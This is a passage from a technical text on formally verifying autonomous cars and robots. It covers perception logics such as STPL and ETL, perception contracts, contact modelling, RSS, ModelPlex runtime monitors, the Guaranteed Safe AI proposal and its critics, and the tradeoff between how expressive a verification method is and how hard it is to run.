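Other logics start from the detector's output. For each frame, a typical perception system produces a list of objects, each with an identity number, a class, a confidence and a *bounding box*, the rectangle around it in the image. In 2018, Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced *Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL), whose formulas describe such lists. Hekmatnejad and colleagues combined it with a logic of regions to obtain *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL), which can also express whether boxes overlap, by how much, and whether one object hides another.

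The requirement that an object never changes class is, in slightly simplified form,

□ ∀Id₁@x. □ ∀Id₂. (Id₁ = Id₂ → C(Id₁) = C(Id₂)).

The quantifier ∀Id₁@x ranges over all objects in the current frame and stores that frame as x, so C(Id₁) remains the class the object had in that frame. The second box covers that frame and all later ones, and any object in them with the same identity must have the same class.

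Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked a requirement of this kind on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, using the output of a detector called SqueezeDet. These are the results for one object in the first three frames:

| Time | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | cyclist | 0.75 |
| 0.04 s | cyclist | 0.57 |
| 0.08 s | pedestrian | 0.65 |

The second-to-last box covers 87 per cent of the last box's area, so the two almost certainly show the same person, and the formula is false. Checking this doesn't require knowing who was actually on the road. Many STPL requirements are similar sanity checks, for example that objects don't jump across the picture between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one point measured by the laser scanner.

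Such checks can also find errors in the human labels used as ground truth for training and scoring detectors. Under one formula, an object that suddenly vanishes away from the edge of the image must have been hidden by another object. Checking this formula against the labels of KITTI's 21 tracking recordings revealed inconsistent uses of "largely occluded" in 17 of them. In one recording of 390 images, the monitor flagged three frames in under two seconds.

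Checking an STL formula on one recorded run takes little computation, but checking an STPL formula on one is PSPACE-hard in general. Much of the computation comes from the object variables. With 20 objects in a frame, a formula with three object variables has 20³ = 8,000 combinations to check, and a fourth variable raises this to 160,000. The running time can also grow with the square of the number of frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a fragment of STPL that restricts how formulas can refer back to several stored frames at once. A monitor can check this fragment in polynomial time if the number of object variables and the size of the spatial formulas are bounded, and their examples need at most four or five object variables. Combining regions stored as lists of rectangles can also take exponential time, which a grid of fixed resolution avoids.

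The main weakness is that "for all objects" covers only *detected* objects, so a detector that never reports anything satisfies the class formula vacuously. Most of the example formulas assume that the detector always detects objects and that a tracker gives each one a unique identity.

A late detection does leave a trace, however. When the car first reports the pedestrian at 23.5 m, an object appears in the middle of the scene that wasn't in the previous frame. This formula, in which ⊙ means "in the previous frame", forbids that:

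□ ∀Id₁. ((C(Id₁) = pedestrian ∧ gap(Id₁) ≤ 24.5 m) → ⊙ ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂).

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a similar formula on another public dataset, nuScenes, to find a car that is missing from one frame and present in the next. On the road, the monitor would raise the alarm only once the detector had found the pedestrian, too late to prevent the violation. It would also raise the alarm for someone who had just stepped out from behind a van, whom no camera could have seen earlier.

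### Contracts on the estimation error

A *perception contract* specifies how wrong the perception system may be. It splits the safety proof into two parts, much as the minimum deceleration did for a retrained braking network. The first part shows, without using images, that the car is safe if its estimates stay within the permitted error. The second part must show that the estimates stay within that error.

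Suppose the car decides to brake when the estimated gap falls to T metres. If the estimate is too long by e metres and the decision comes t seconds late, the true gap at that moment is T − e − 15t. It must be at least 24.5 m, so the contract is

e + 15t ≤ T − 24.5.

With T = 25, errors and delays together must use up no more than half a metre. A camera with ten frames a second cannot guarantee this even with perfect estimates, because the pedestrian may come within 25 m just after a frame, and the car covers 1.5 m before the next. The earlier runs worked only because a frame happened to fall at exactly 25 m. With T = 30, the allowance is 5.5 m. Waiting for a frame can use up 1.5 m and one missed frame another 1.5 m, which leaves 2.5 m for errors in the estimated distance. But the car then brakes earlier than it needs to when its estimates are good.

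The first part of the proof is an ordinary hybrid-systems problem with two bounded uncertainties, so existing tools can handle it. The second part usually relies on tests or a statistical method such as conformal prediction, because proving it would again require a model of all the images. No useful value of e exists for a pedestrian the detector misses altogether. Engineers can restrict the contract to conditions such as daylight and clean lenses, but then the car has to recognise when those conditions hold. Seshia and colleagues want designers to derive such assumptions automatically and have the car monitor them while it drives. In 2017 they reported only preliminary success in simple cases.

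### Reference images as predicates

Each of these methods relies on someone to turn images into objects or distances. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) removes this step from the specification by defining predicates through example images (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*). An engineer specifies "the gripper is holding the object" by supplying one or more pictures of a gripper holding it.

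A pretrained network called an encoder turns every image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar scenes usually get similar lists. If z is the embedding of the current image and Z is the set of embeddings of the reference images, a typical predicate is

min<sub>z′∈Z</sub> d(z, z′) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two embeddings. The predicate is true if the current image is close enough to at least one reference image. An engineer can instead require the distance to be large, or use the furthest reference image. Formulas combine these predicates with "not", "and" and "until", which also provide "always" and "eventually". There is no "next" and there are no time bounds, so the half-second braking deadline has no direct translation.

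Robustness works much as it does in STL. In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the formula requires the object to stay ungrasped. The distance threshold is 0.409, and the distances in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin shrinks from 0.082 to 0.035 and then 0.006, and becomes negative in the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object. These numbers have no physical unit, so an engineer cannot compare them with a physical margin such as half a metre.

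### Choosing the threshold

The monitor's reports depend on the threshold ε, which the formula does not determine. Kapoor and colleagues calibrate it on recorded runs for which they know when the intended predicate was true. They measure *precision*, the share of reported frames in which the predicate was true, and *recall*, the share of true frames that the monitor reported. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). One method tries every distance in the recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1.

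The other method uses conformal prediction to favour recall. For each recording, it takes the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate was true, since a smaller threshold would have missed at least one of them. With 40 recordings and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. If a new run is exchangeable with the recordings, then with probability at least 0.9 the monitor will catch every frame in which the predicate is true, but this guarantee doesn't limit false reports.

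Kapoor and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. For the predicate "the car has reached its goal", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. They describe this threshold as suited to safety-critical monitoring, where missing an event is often worse than a false alarm. But for a formula such as "eventually reach the goal", a false positive makes the monitor accept a run that failed. High recall protects people when the predicate describes something to avoid, and for that predicate the conformal threshold slightly lowered recall, from 0.94 to 0.92.

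The monitor agreed with the truth in 98.6 per cent of frames for the goal predicate, but its F1 score of 0.85 is a better measure. The agreement rate, precision and recall together imply that the car was at its goal in only about 5 per cent of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have agreed with the truth about 95 per cent of the time.

### Results on robot arms

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on robot arms. In the simulated tasks, they compared it with PCA-kmeans and logpZO, two methods that measure how much an embedding differs from those of successful runs. For real robots, they used recordings from the DROID dataset and compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that judged from an image whether each phase of the task was complete.

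| Task | F1, ETL | F1, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 0.897 | 0.852 (PCA-kmeans) |
| Sorting blocks by colour, simulated | 0.593 | 0.585 (PCA-kmeans) |
| Picking and placing, simulated | 0.961 | 0.992 (logpZO) |
| Tasks in several phases, real robot | 0.813 | 0.390 (Qwen2-VL-2B) |

ETL averages 0.817 over the three simulated tasks, compared with 0.790 for logpZO. With the conformal threshold, ETL's average drops to 0.789 and it no longer leads. Its score of 0.593 on the sorting task would be too low for a safety monitor, though the other methods did no better.

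The large difference on real robots comes from only five episodes, and the language model scored higher in the one with the most phases, 0.585 to 0.531. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, while ETL used an encoder from a video model trained on DROID itself. The result shows that a well-matched encoder can beat a small general-purpose model, but not how ETL compares with a current one.

A further test on DROID used 25 episodes in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it, 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. For "released", recall was 1.000, but precision was only 0.162 and agreement with the truth was 0.163, which means the monitor reported a release in nearly every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go of it.

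They nevertheless report that the monitor identified the order "hold, then release" correctly in every episode. But if "released" is almost always true, any detected hold followed by another frame will satisfy that formula. Every episode in the test contained a real release after a grasp, so a monitor that couldn't recognise releases could still get a perfect score.

### What a proof about images establishes

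Suppose someone proves that a car's camera image never comes within ε of any reference image of a pedestrian who is too close, as its ETL specification requires. This proof concerns distances between lists of numbers. It establishes that the car keeps its 2 m gap only if the image is within ε of a reference image whenever a pedestrian is less than 2 m away. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of match between an embedding formula and a formula about the world *semantic correspondence*. They define it exactly, but their evidence for it is experimental.

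An ETL predicate cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same image, whichever encoder it uses, because an embedding depends only on the image. For example, a street with a child hidden behind a van can look exactly like the same street without the child. The same limit applies to any detector that judges single images, including one whose output an STPL formula checks.

Earlier frames sometimes supply the missing information. A robot has released an object only if it was holding it before, so a single image can't establish "released". The formula ◇(holding ∧ ◇open) expresses this order with two predicates that are closer to being visible in one image. Likewise, a car that detected the child walking behind the van can store that information. If the child was already behind the van when it came into view, no earlier frame helps, and the designer has to make an assumption about the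 street or slow the car down.

Where images do contain the information, the missing premise is a claim about data. Wing suggests including this claim in the verification problem, so that one proves "given data D, the learned model M satisfies P". D would describe the images the car may encounter, for example as a class of probability distributions. No detector works on every distribution, so whoever specifies D has to make assumptions about images nobody has seen yet, and these are probably the same assumptions that went into training the detector. If the developers never thought of pedestrians in dark clothes, such pedestrians will be missing from both the training data and D, and the proof will succeed without covering them.

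Wing compares this circularity to that of ordinary verification, where a proof also depends on a correct description of the environment. She proposes checking D by separate means, such as statistical tests, or starting with a D small enough for people to inspect and revising it as failures turn up. Engineers can check an assumption about the street, such as "the pedestrian stands still", by reading it, but they can check a distribution over images with 1.8 million numbers each only by sampling it and comparing the samples with what cameras record.

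## The physical world: contact, other agents and incomplete models

The braking model's main physical assumptions are that the pedestrian stands still and that the brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s². Either may be false on a real street. The deceleration, for example, depends on four tyres, each of which may grip the road or skid.

### Touching things

A robot's hybrid automaton needs a separate mode for each combination of contact states because the forces differ. Each point where the robot can touch something may be open (not touching) or closed, so n points give up to 2ⁿ combinations. A closed point can stick or slide, which raises the limit to 3ⁿ.

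| System | Contact points | Open or closed | Open, sticking or sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on four tyres | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| Walking robot, four corners per foot | 8 | 256 | 6,561 |
| Robot hand, three points on each of five fingers | 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,907 |

Many of these combinations can't occur in practice, but a verifier has to rule them out. A tiny change in the angle of a foot also changes which corner lands first, so a set of nearby starting states soon spreads over many locations. Reachability tools need much more computation when this happens.

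Even a single contact point can cause trouble. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up from the ground at 9.81 m/s, and it keeps half its speed at each bounce. A flight that starts at speed v lasts 2v/9.81 seconds, so the flights last

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 s.

The ball makes infinitely many jumps in 4 s. Specialists call this *Zeno behaviour*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts.

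A simulator that calculates the time of every bounce reaches the tenth at 3.996 s and the twentieth at 3.999996 s, and never reaches 4 s. The problem can be harder to notice in a proof. If a robot arm in the same model swings into a person at 5 s, a verifier will correctly report that no run reaches the collision, because no run reaches 5 s.

The usual repairs change the model:

- The ball stays on the ground once its rebound speed is below some limit. With a limit of 1 cm/s, it comes to rest at the tenth bounce.
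- A stiff, damped spring replaces the rigid ground. The velocity then changes continuously, but the simulator needs very short time steps during contact.
- The simulator uses fixed time steps and computes the total effect of the contact forces over each one, so that all bounces within a step merge.

Some proofs don't require counting bounces. The quantity v²/2 + 9.81h, where h is the height, stays constant in flight and falls to a quarter of its value at each bounce. It starts at 48.1, so the ball never rises above 4.905 m, however often it bounces.

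In 2013, Michael Posa, Mark Tobenkin and Russ Tedrake applied certificates of this kind to robots with impacts and friction. They avoided listing the modes by describing each contact with three conditions: the distance between the bodies is not negative, the force pushing them apart is not negative, and at least one of the two is zero. A numerical optimiser then searches for a polynomial certificate valid for all states and forces that meet these conditions. Their examples included models of a walking robot and a perching aircraft that are much simpler than a complete humanoid or a hand with 15 contact points.

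### What other people might do

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the form of a theorem about an autonomous system as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still fail if φ is false or if ψ leaves out something people care about. On a road, φ has to cover the behaviour of other people.

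If φ allows the pedestrian to do anything, the verifier will reject every controller, because the pedestrian can run into the car whatever it does. If φ requires them to stand still, the proof succeeds but doesn't cover pedestrians who walk. As a compromise, φ can limit their speed to w m/s. A pedestrian can then come up to 2.5w metres closer during the 2.5 s the car takes to stop, so the car must detect them at a distance of at least 22.5 + 2 + 2.5w metres to keep the 2 m gap while it is moving.

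| Assumed speed towards the car | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 24.5 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 25 m |
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 28 m |
| 5 m/s (running) | 37 m |

Each wider assumption makes the car brake earlier or drive more slowly. The requirement must also stop applying once the car has stopped, since the pedestrian may keep walking.

Designers can instead try to learn a model of human behaviour from data. One method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers drivers' goals from their actions. Seshia and colleagues caution that its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features of the scene the designer includes. They want the model to include the remaining uncertainty so that the verifier has to allow for it.

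*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, writes assumptions about other road users into explicit rules. One rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b<sub>max</sub>. The rear car may still accelerate at a during its response time ρ, and after that it brakes at b<sub>min</sub> or harder. If the rear car travels at v and the front car at u, the safe distance is

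vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b<sub>min</sub>) − u² / (2b<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b<sub>min</sub> = 7.5 m/s² and b<sub>max</sub> = 9 m/s². The distance is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 17.07 − 12.5 = 12.3 m. If the front car could stop dead, for example by hitting a fallen tree, the last term would disappear and the distance would double to 24.8 m.

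RSS excludes the tree by design. It is meant to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a crash, and that no crashes happen if everyone follows them. This guarantee is weaker than never being in a crash, but a controller can meet it. The formula does not fix the values of its constants, so the choice of b<sub>max</sub> determines which real emergency stops the proof covers.

Traffic law is another source of rules. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues wrote German motorway rules as formulas in metric temporal logic, using the traffic regulations and court decisions, and checked them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. In simplified form, their rule on following distance is

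□((same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬recent cut-in) → safe distance).

The "recent cut-in" exception gives a driver a few seconds to restore the following distance after another car moves into the gap. Without it, a carefully driven car could break the rule because of what another driver did.

Such formulas work better as requirements on the autonomous car than as assumptions about everyone else. People speed and follow too closely, so a proof that assumes they obey the rules does not apply to much of ordinary traffic.

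### Checking the model while driving

The car should at least detect when an assumption is false. Seshia and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions, an approach they call *introspective* environment modelling. The assumptions must be quick to check and sufficient to guarantee the requirement. Ideally, they should also be as weak as possible, and clear enough for the car to explain to a human operator why it may be unable to meet the requirement.

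These aims conflict even in the braking example. With detection at 25 m, the weakest sufficient assumption is that the pedestrian comes at most half a metre closer before the car stops. The car can't confirm that until it has stopped. It can check at every moment that the pedestrian approaches at no more than 0.2 m/s, but this assumption is stronger than necessary because it rules out someone who takes one quick step of 40 cm and then stands still, even though the car would stop far enough away from them.

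ModelPlex, a part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, generates such checks automatically. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, explain it with a car that approaches an obstacle and may accelerate or brake. ModelPlex derives two monitors from a formula proved in differential dynamic logic, along with a proof that the monitors are correct. The *controller monitor* checks that the model permits the chosen action. Here, the car may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for a full control period. The *model monitor* also compares the car's motion during the period with the differential equations. As long as the model monitor returns "true", the run is safe, though the monitor may raise false alarms.

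For the braking car, suppose the model allows disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s², so that the deceleration is between 7 and 8 m/s². After braking from 15 m/s for 0.1 s, the car's speed must be between 14.2 and 14.3 m/s. On a wet road, where the car slows at only 5 m/s², its speed is 14.5 m/s, and the model monitor returns "false". This is too late to prevent a collision, because the pedestrian is by then 16 m away and the car will hit them at about 7 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

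Fulton and Platzer describe what a learning controller can do after such an alarm. While the model monitor returns "true", the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. When it returns "false", the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version then rewards the learner for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements. In experiments, this quickly brought the system back to states that the model covers. Until it returns to those states, the system has no safety guarantee unless someone can bound how far reality departs from the model.

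Their other method starts with several models, discards those that the observations contradict, and requires control decisions to satisfy the controller monitors of all that remain. A car with a dry-road and a wet-road model would have to drive as if the road were wet until its measurements ruled that out. Under the wet-road model, it could go no faster than about 12.8 m/s if it had to stop 2 m short of a pedestrian detected at 25 m. The method avoids the late alarm, provided that one of the models is right, but it makes the car drive more slowly.

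*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of an IEEE working group, describes the response to an alarm as an open problem. A monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Someone also has to verify whichever fallback the designers choose. The paper also calls for methods to distinguish a vehicle that has left its intended operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. The first may only need to turn back, whereas the second can't rely on its proof even within those conditions.

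### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of verification to AI systems in general. Their co-authors include Seshia, Russell, Tegmark and Wing. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in highly capable systems, partly because people or other AI systems may be actively looking for inputs that cause failures. The proposal requires three components:

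- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

These correspond closely to the model, the property and the verifier in the braking example. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification as a *rulebook*, a set of prioritized rules, each of which may be a temporal formula, a probability bound or a cost function. The world model describes the scenarios in which the car is meant to operate, including weather and other people. While the car drives, monitors check that these assumptions hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over. It has to meet only a smaller set of safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions.

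The world model is supposed to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of a human can be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. As with the pedestrian, someone must still decide how large the set should be. A specification can also use a neural network to evaluate a predicate such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", but then the proof depends on what the network has learned.

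### Whether a proof can cover the world

Critics object that proofs apply to models, and that nobody can build accurate enough models of the situations that matter most. For instance, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal property checking on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out design errors for all permitted inputs, but it didn't show that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the parachute, the rockets and the Martian air.

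Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, and one of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an hour's drive at ten steps a second, or 36,000 steps, this bound is 96.5 per cent if ε is one in a million, but under 3 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. The calculation is correct, but it needs a trustworthy value of ε. A model that omits pedestrians in dark clothes because nobody thought of them provides no way to estimate how often it will be wrong.

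They also argue that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to predict the results of one course of action well enough for it to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People might also be unable to audit the system's own model.

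Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A million test kilometres on dry roads, for example, provide little evidence about safety on wet ones. But the guarantee still depends on the model being accurate, which is the critics' main point. The remaining disagreement is about which domains have good enough models. Models of brakes and aircraft controllers are fairly good, but models of biology, which some of the more ambitious proposals would require, are not. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", though he broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

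Later papers make the objection more precise. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that if the class of models an agent can consider is wrong, a policy may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. It adds that verifying one policy against one model doesn't show where the agent will end up if it keeps learning. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a program may be provably safe while the deployed system is not, unless the description that links the two is adequate. In the braking example, the deceleration of 7.5 m/s² is part of that description and has to be checked on a test track.

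### Progress since 2024

One way to get a better model is to learn it in a form that tools can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, and use both to detect and correct deviations from its specification. It cites earlier work that learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, but the combined system is still a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, finds much less direct safety evidence for learned world models than in neighbouring fields such as control and robotics.

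Another way is to replace the learned component with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a program extracts Python code from a neural network trained to add numbers. His team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of such extraction with a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their mother. A car's braking rule can probably be written down as an algorithm, but its pedestrian detector probably can't.

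The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put the proposal into practice with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. Its original plan included AI for physical systems such as energy grids, with quantitative safety guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme later dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, although the existing projects continue.

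ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending software against attack, and does not say that physical modelling had failed. The changes are therefore weak evidence for the critics, but they also mean fewer demonstrations that could prove the critics wrong. Software is an easier place to start because a program's behaviour follows from its code much more closely than a car's does from its equations of motion. Even for software, a proof covers only part of the system. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites an earlier US project whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, though the proofs covered the helicopter's software and not its flight.

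Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, expects AI to do more of the proof search, leaving people to scrutinise the specifications and assumptions. The thesis also includes plans for run-time checks that incoming observations agree with the model of the environment, as ModelPlex does for a car. It lists robots in human environments as a possible later application.

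## Does a richer language have to be harder to verify?

For robots and cars, which are harder to model than software, a common argument holds that nobody can have both a faithful model and a proof:

1. A faithful model of an autonomous system needs continuous, uncertain and learned parts.
2. Each such part makes verification more expensive or undecidable.
3. Therefore nobody can verify faithful models at a useful scale.

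Researchers usually state only parts of this tradeoff. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of notations for time, describes "a fundamental trade-off" between expressiveness and decidability. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the number of interacting components, since the state space grows exponentially with that number, and concludes that engineers must combine verification with testing. Manganaris and colleagues see a struggle to balance the strength of a method's guarantees against the complexity of the specifications, policies and systems it supports. The 2008 survey is about languages, the driving paper is about system size, and Manganaris and colleagues are mostly about guarantees, but the argument above treats all three as one quantity.

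### Four quantities

In the braking example, an engineer can change each quantity separately. Replacing clocks with differential equations makes the model more expressive. Adding a half-second deadline makes the property more expressive, and adding a second pedestrian makes the system larger. Accepting 95 per cent confidence instead of a proof weakens the guarantee.

| Method | Model can include | Property can include | Size handled | Guarantee |
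|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL or CTL model checking | finitely many states | order of events; in CTL, also what remains possible | often millions of states, sometimes far more | proof for every run |
| Timed automata | clocks | deadlines | a few clocks, many discrete states | proof for every run |
| Hybrid automata, reachable sets | differential equations, jumps | avoiding unsafe states | 125,000 variables without jumps; sometimes not even four with a difficult guard | proof up to a time limit, or "unknown" |
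| Hybrid automata, VeriLHyS | linear or polynomial flows, jumps | any LTL formula | 2 to 10 variables | proof for unlimited time, or "unknown" |
| Differential dynamic logic | differential equations with symbolic constants | mainly safety | small models, often with a person's help | proof for unlimited time |
| Closed loop with a neural network | physics and a network | avoiding or reaching states by a deadline | about 12 variables and 1,000 units | proof up to a time limit, or "unknown" |
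| MDPs with PCTL | choices, known probabilities | probability thresholds, step limits | millions of states | probability bound for every policy |
| Statistical model checking | anything a simulator can run | anything a monitor can check on a finite run | no limit on the number of states | estimate with stated confidence |
| STL monitoring | no model needed | deadlines, real-valued margins | any system that produces signals | verdict on one run |

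In the table, a richer property language doesn't always limit a method to smaller systems. VeriLHyS handles richer properties than the reachability tools do, but only for much smaller systems. STL monitoring also has a rich property language, yet it works on systems of any size because it checks only a single run. The value of a weaker guarantee depends on the application. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

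Some requirements don't fit into any single row. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that, when asked, replies within 30 seconds with at least 80 per cent probability. He would also like to verify that the robot believes it has been asked and intends to reply. A formula for all of this combines time, probability, belief and intention, and he says that researchers have not yet studied such combinations in great detail.

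### Expressiveness and succinctness

First-order logic and LTL express the same properties, but they differ in complexity because they differ in *succinctness*, or how briefly a language can state a property.

Suppose a car has ten true-or-false sensor readings, p₁ to p₁₀, and b means that it brakes. Its designers want it to be consistent, so that whenever all ten readings are the same at two steps, the car makes the same decision at both. In first-order logic this is

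∀x ∀y (((p₁(x) ↔ p₁(y)) ∧ … ∧ (p₁₀(x) ↔ p₁₀(y))) → (b(x) ↔ b(y))),

where ↔ means "both true or both false". The formula needs only 11 comparisons. But an automaton that reads the trace must remember the car's decision for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of readings, so it needs at least 2<sup>1,024</sup> states. An LTL formula with n parts gives an automaton with roughly 2ⁿ states, so an LTL formula for this requirement must have on the order of a thousand parts.

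The automaton is the same size whichever language the engineer uses. First-order logic only makes the formula shorter, and complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the formula. Comparing two languages by their complexity classes can be misleading when the same requirement is much longer in one than in the other.

Neither LTL nor CTL is more expressive than the other, yet their model-checking times differ. CTL* includes both, and whether it is harder than LTL depends on the task. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and CTL*, but satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for LTL, EXPTIME-complete for CTL, and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*.

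Some small additions, such as exact delays in MTL or a single stopwatch in a timed automaton, make a problem undecidable because they let a system copy unlimited information exactly. O-minimal automata can't do this, so they can remain decidable despite their much richer motion. A richer language is therefore not always harder to verify. However, the physical systems in robotics need one of the features that make verification harder, which is carrying values over from one mode to the next. A car, for example, keeps its speed at the moment its brakes engage.

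### Worst cases and actual running times

*Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) says that formal guarantees come with high computational complexity, but also that decades of work have made formal methods an integral part of developing modern computing systems. Both can be true because a complexity class describes the hardest inputs. Exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet in 2026 three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, while no tool could prove the docking problem, which has four state variables.

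How much a tool benefits from a system's structure can depend on details unrelated to expressiveness. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) credits symbolic methods with gains of orders of magnitude but calls them brittle. For example, the size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it reads its variables. Suppose a robot has two sensors in each of 20 zones, and a predicate is true if both sensors in some zone report an obstacle. A diagram that reads the sensors zone by zone has 42 nodes. If it reads the first sensor of every zone before any of the second ones, it has about 2.1 million.

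The savings from symmetry reduction, which treats states as equal if they differ only in which robot is which, vary just as much. Ten robots with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states. If the robots are fully interchangeable, only the number of robots in each state matters, which leaves 286 cases. If they stand in a ring and interact only with their neighbours, the checker can merge only states that are rotations of each other, which leaves about 105,000. If every robot is different, the checker can't merge any states.

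Finite abstractions, which divide a continuous state space into N cells, face a firmer limit. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats such an abstraction as lossy compression and proves a lower bound on the average squared distance between the system's real trajectories and the abstraction's. With n state variables, this bound shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−2/n</sup>. Making the typical distance ten times smaller therefore requires about 10ⁿ times as many cells. That is 100 times as many for a car described by its gap and speed, and a trillion times as many for a quadrotor with 12 variables. More complicated motion also raises the bound.

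The theorem covers deterministic systems without inputs, and it concerns the average error over all starting states. A safety proof may need precision only near the unsafe states, so it can sometimes use large cells elsewhere. The bound also doesn't apply to methods that have no cells, such as the barrier certificate for the braking car. This is consistent with the trend Manganaris and colleagues report in robot learning, from discrete abstractions towards scalable numerical methods.

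### How faithful the model has to be

Another problem with the argument is that a single property can sometimes be proved with a much cruder model, rather than a faithful model of the whole system. The model in which the car brakes at 7.26 m/s² or more contains nothing about neural networks, but it is enough to prove that the car keeps the 2 m gap with any network that meets this limit.

Fisher puts a robot's important decisions into a small "rational agent" and verifies that part separately from the low-level control. He told Muehlhauser that people can still read a large set of such an agent's rules, but that proof methods don't scale as well. He therefore wants to keep the agent small, and hopes that a suitable logical language can express in 1,000 or even 100 rules what would otherwise take 100,000. The proof shows that the agent makes the right decisions, but not that the motors carry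 them out.

Leaving things out works only if engineers know enough about them to bound their effects. Jansen and colleagues note that robots often have no usable analytic model, for instance when a task involves a lot of contact. Leahy and colleagues add that designers cannot model unknown aspects of the environment. In such cases the argument's conclusion may be right, but the reason is missing knowledge rather than an overly rich language.

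### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that the contracts fit together. Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion combined states, but a tool that checks them separately has only 3,000 states to check.

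For the braking car, the contracts could be:

- The detector reports a stationary pedestrian while the gap is still at least 25 m.
- The planner sends a braking command within 0.1 s of a report.
- The brakes take hold within 0.4 s of a command and slow the car by at least 7.5 m/s².

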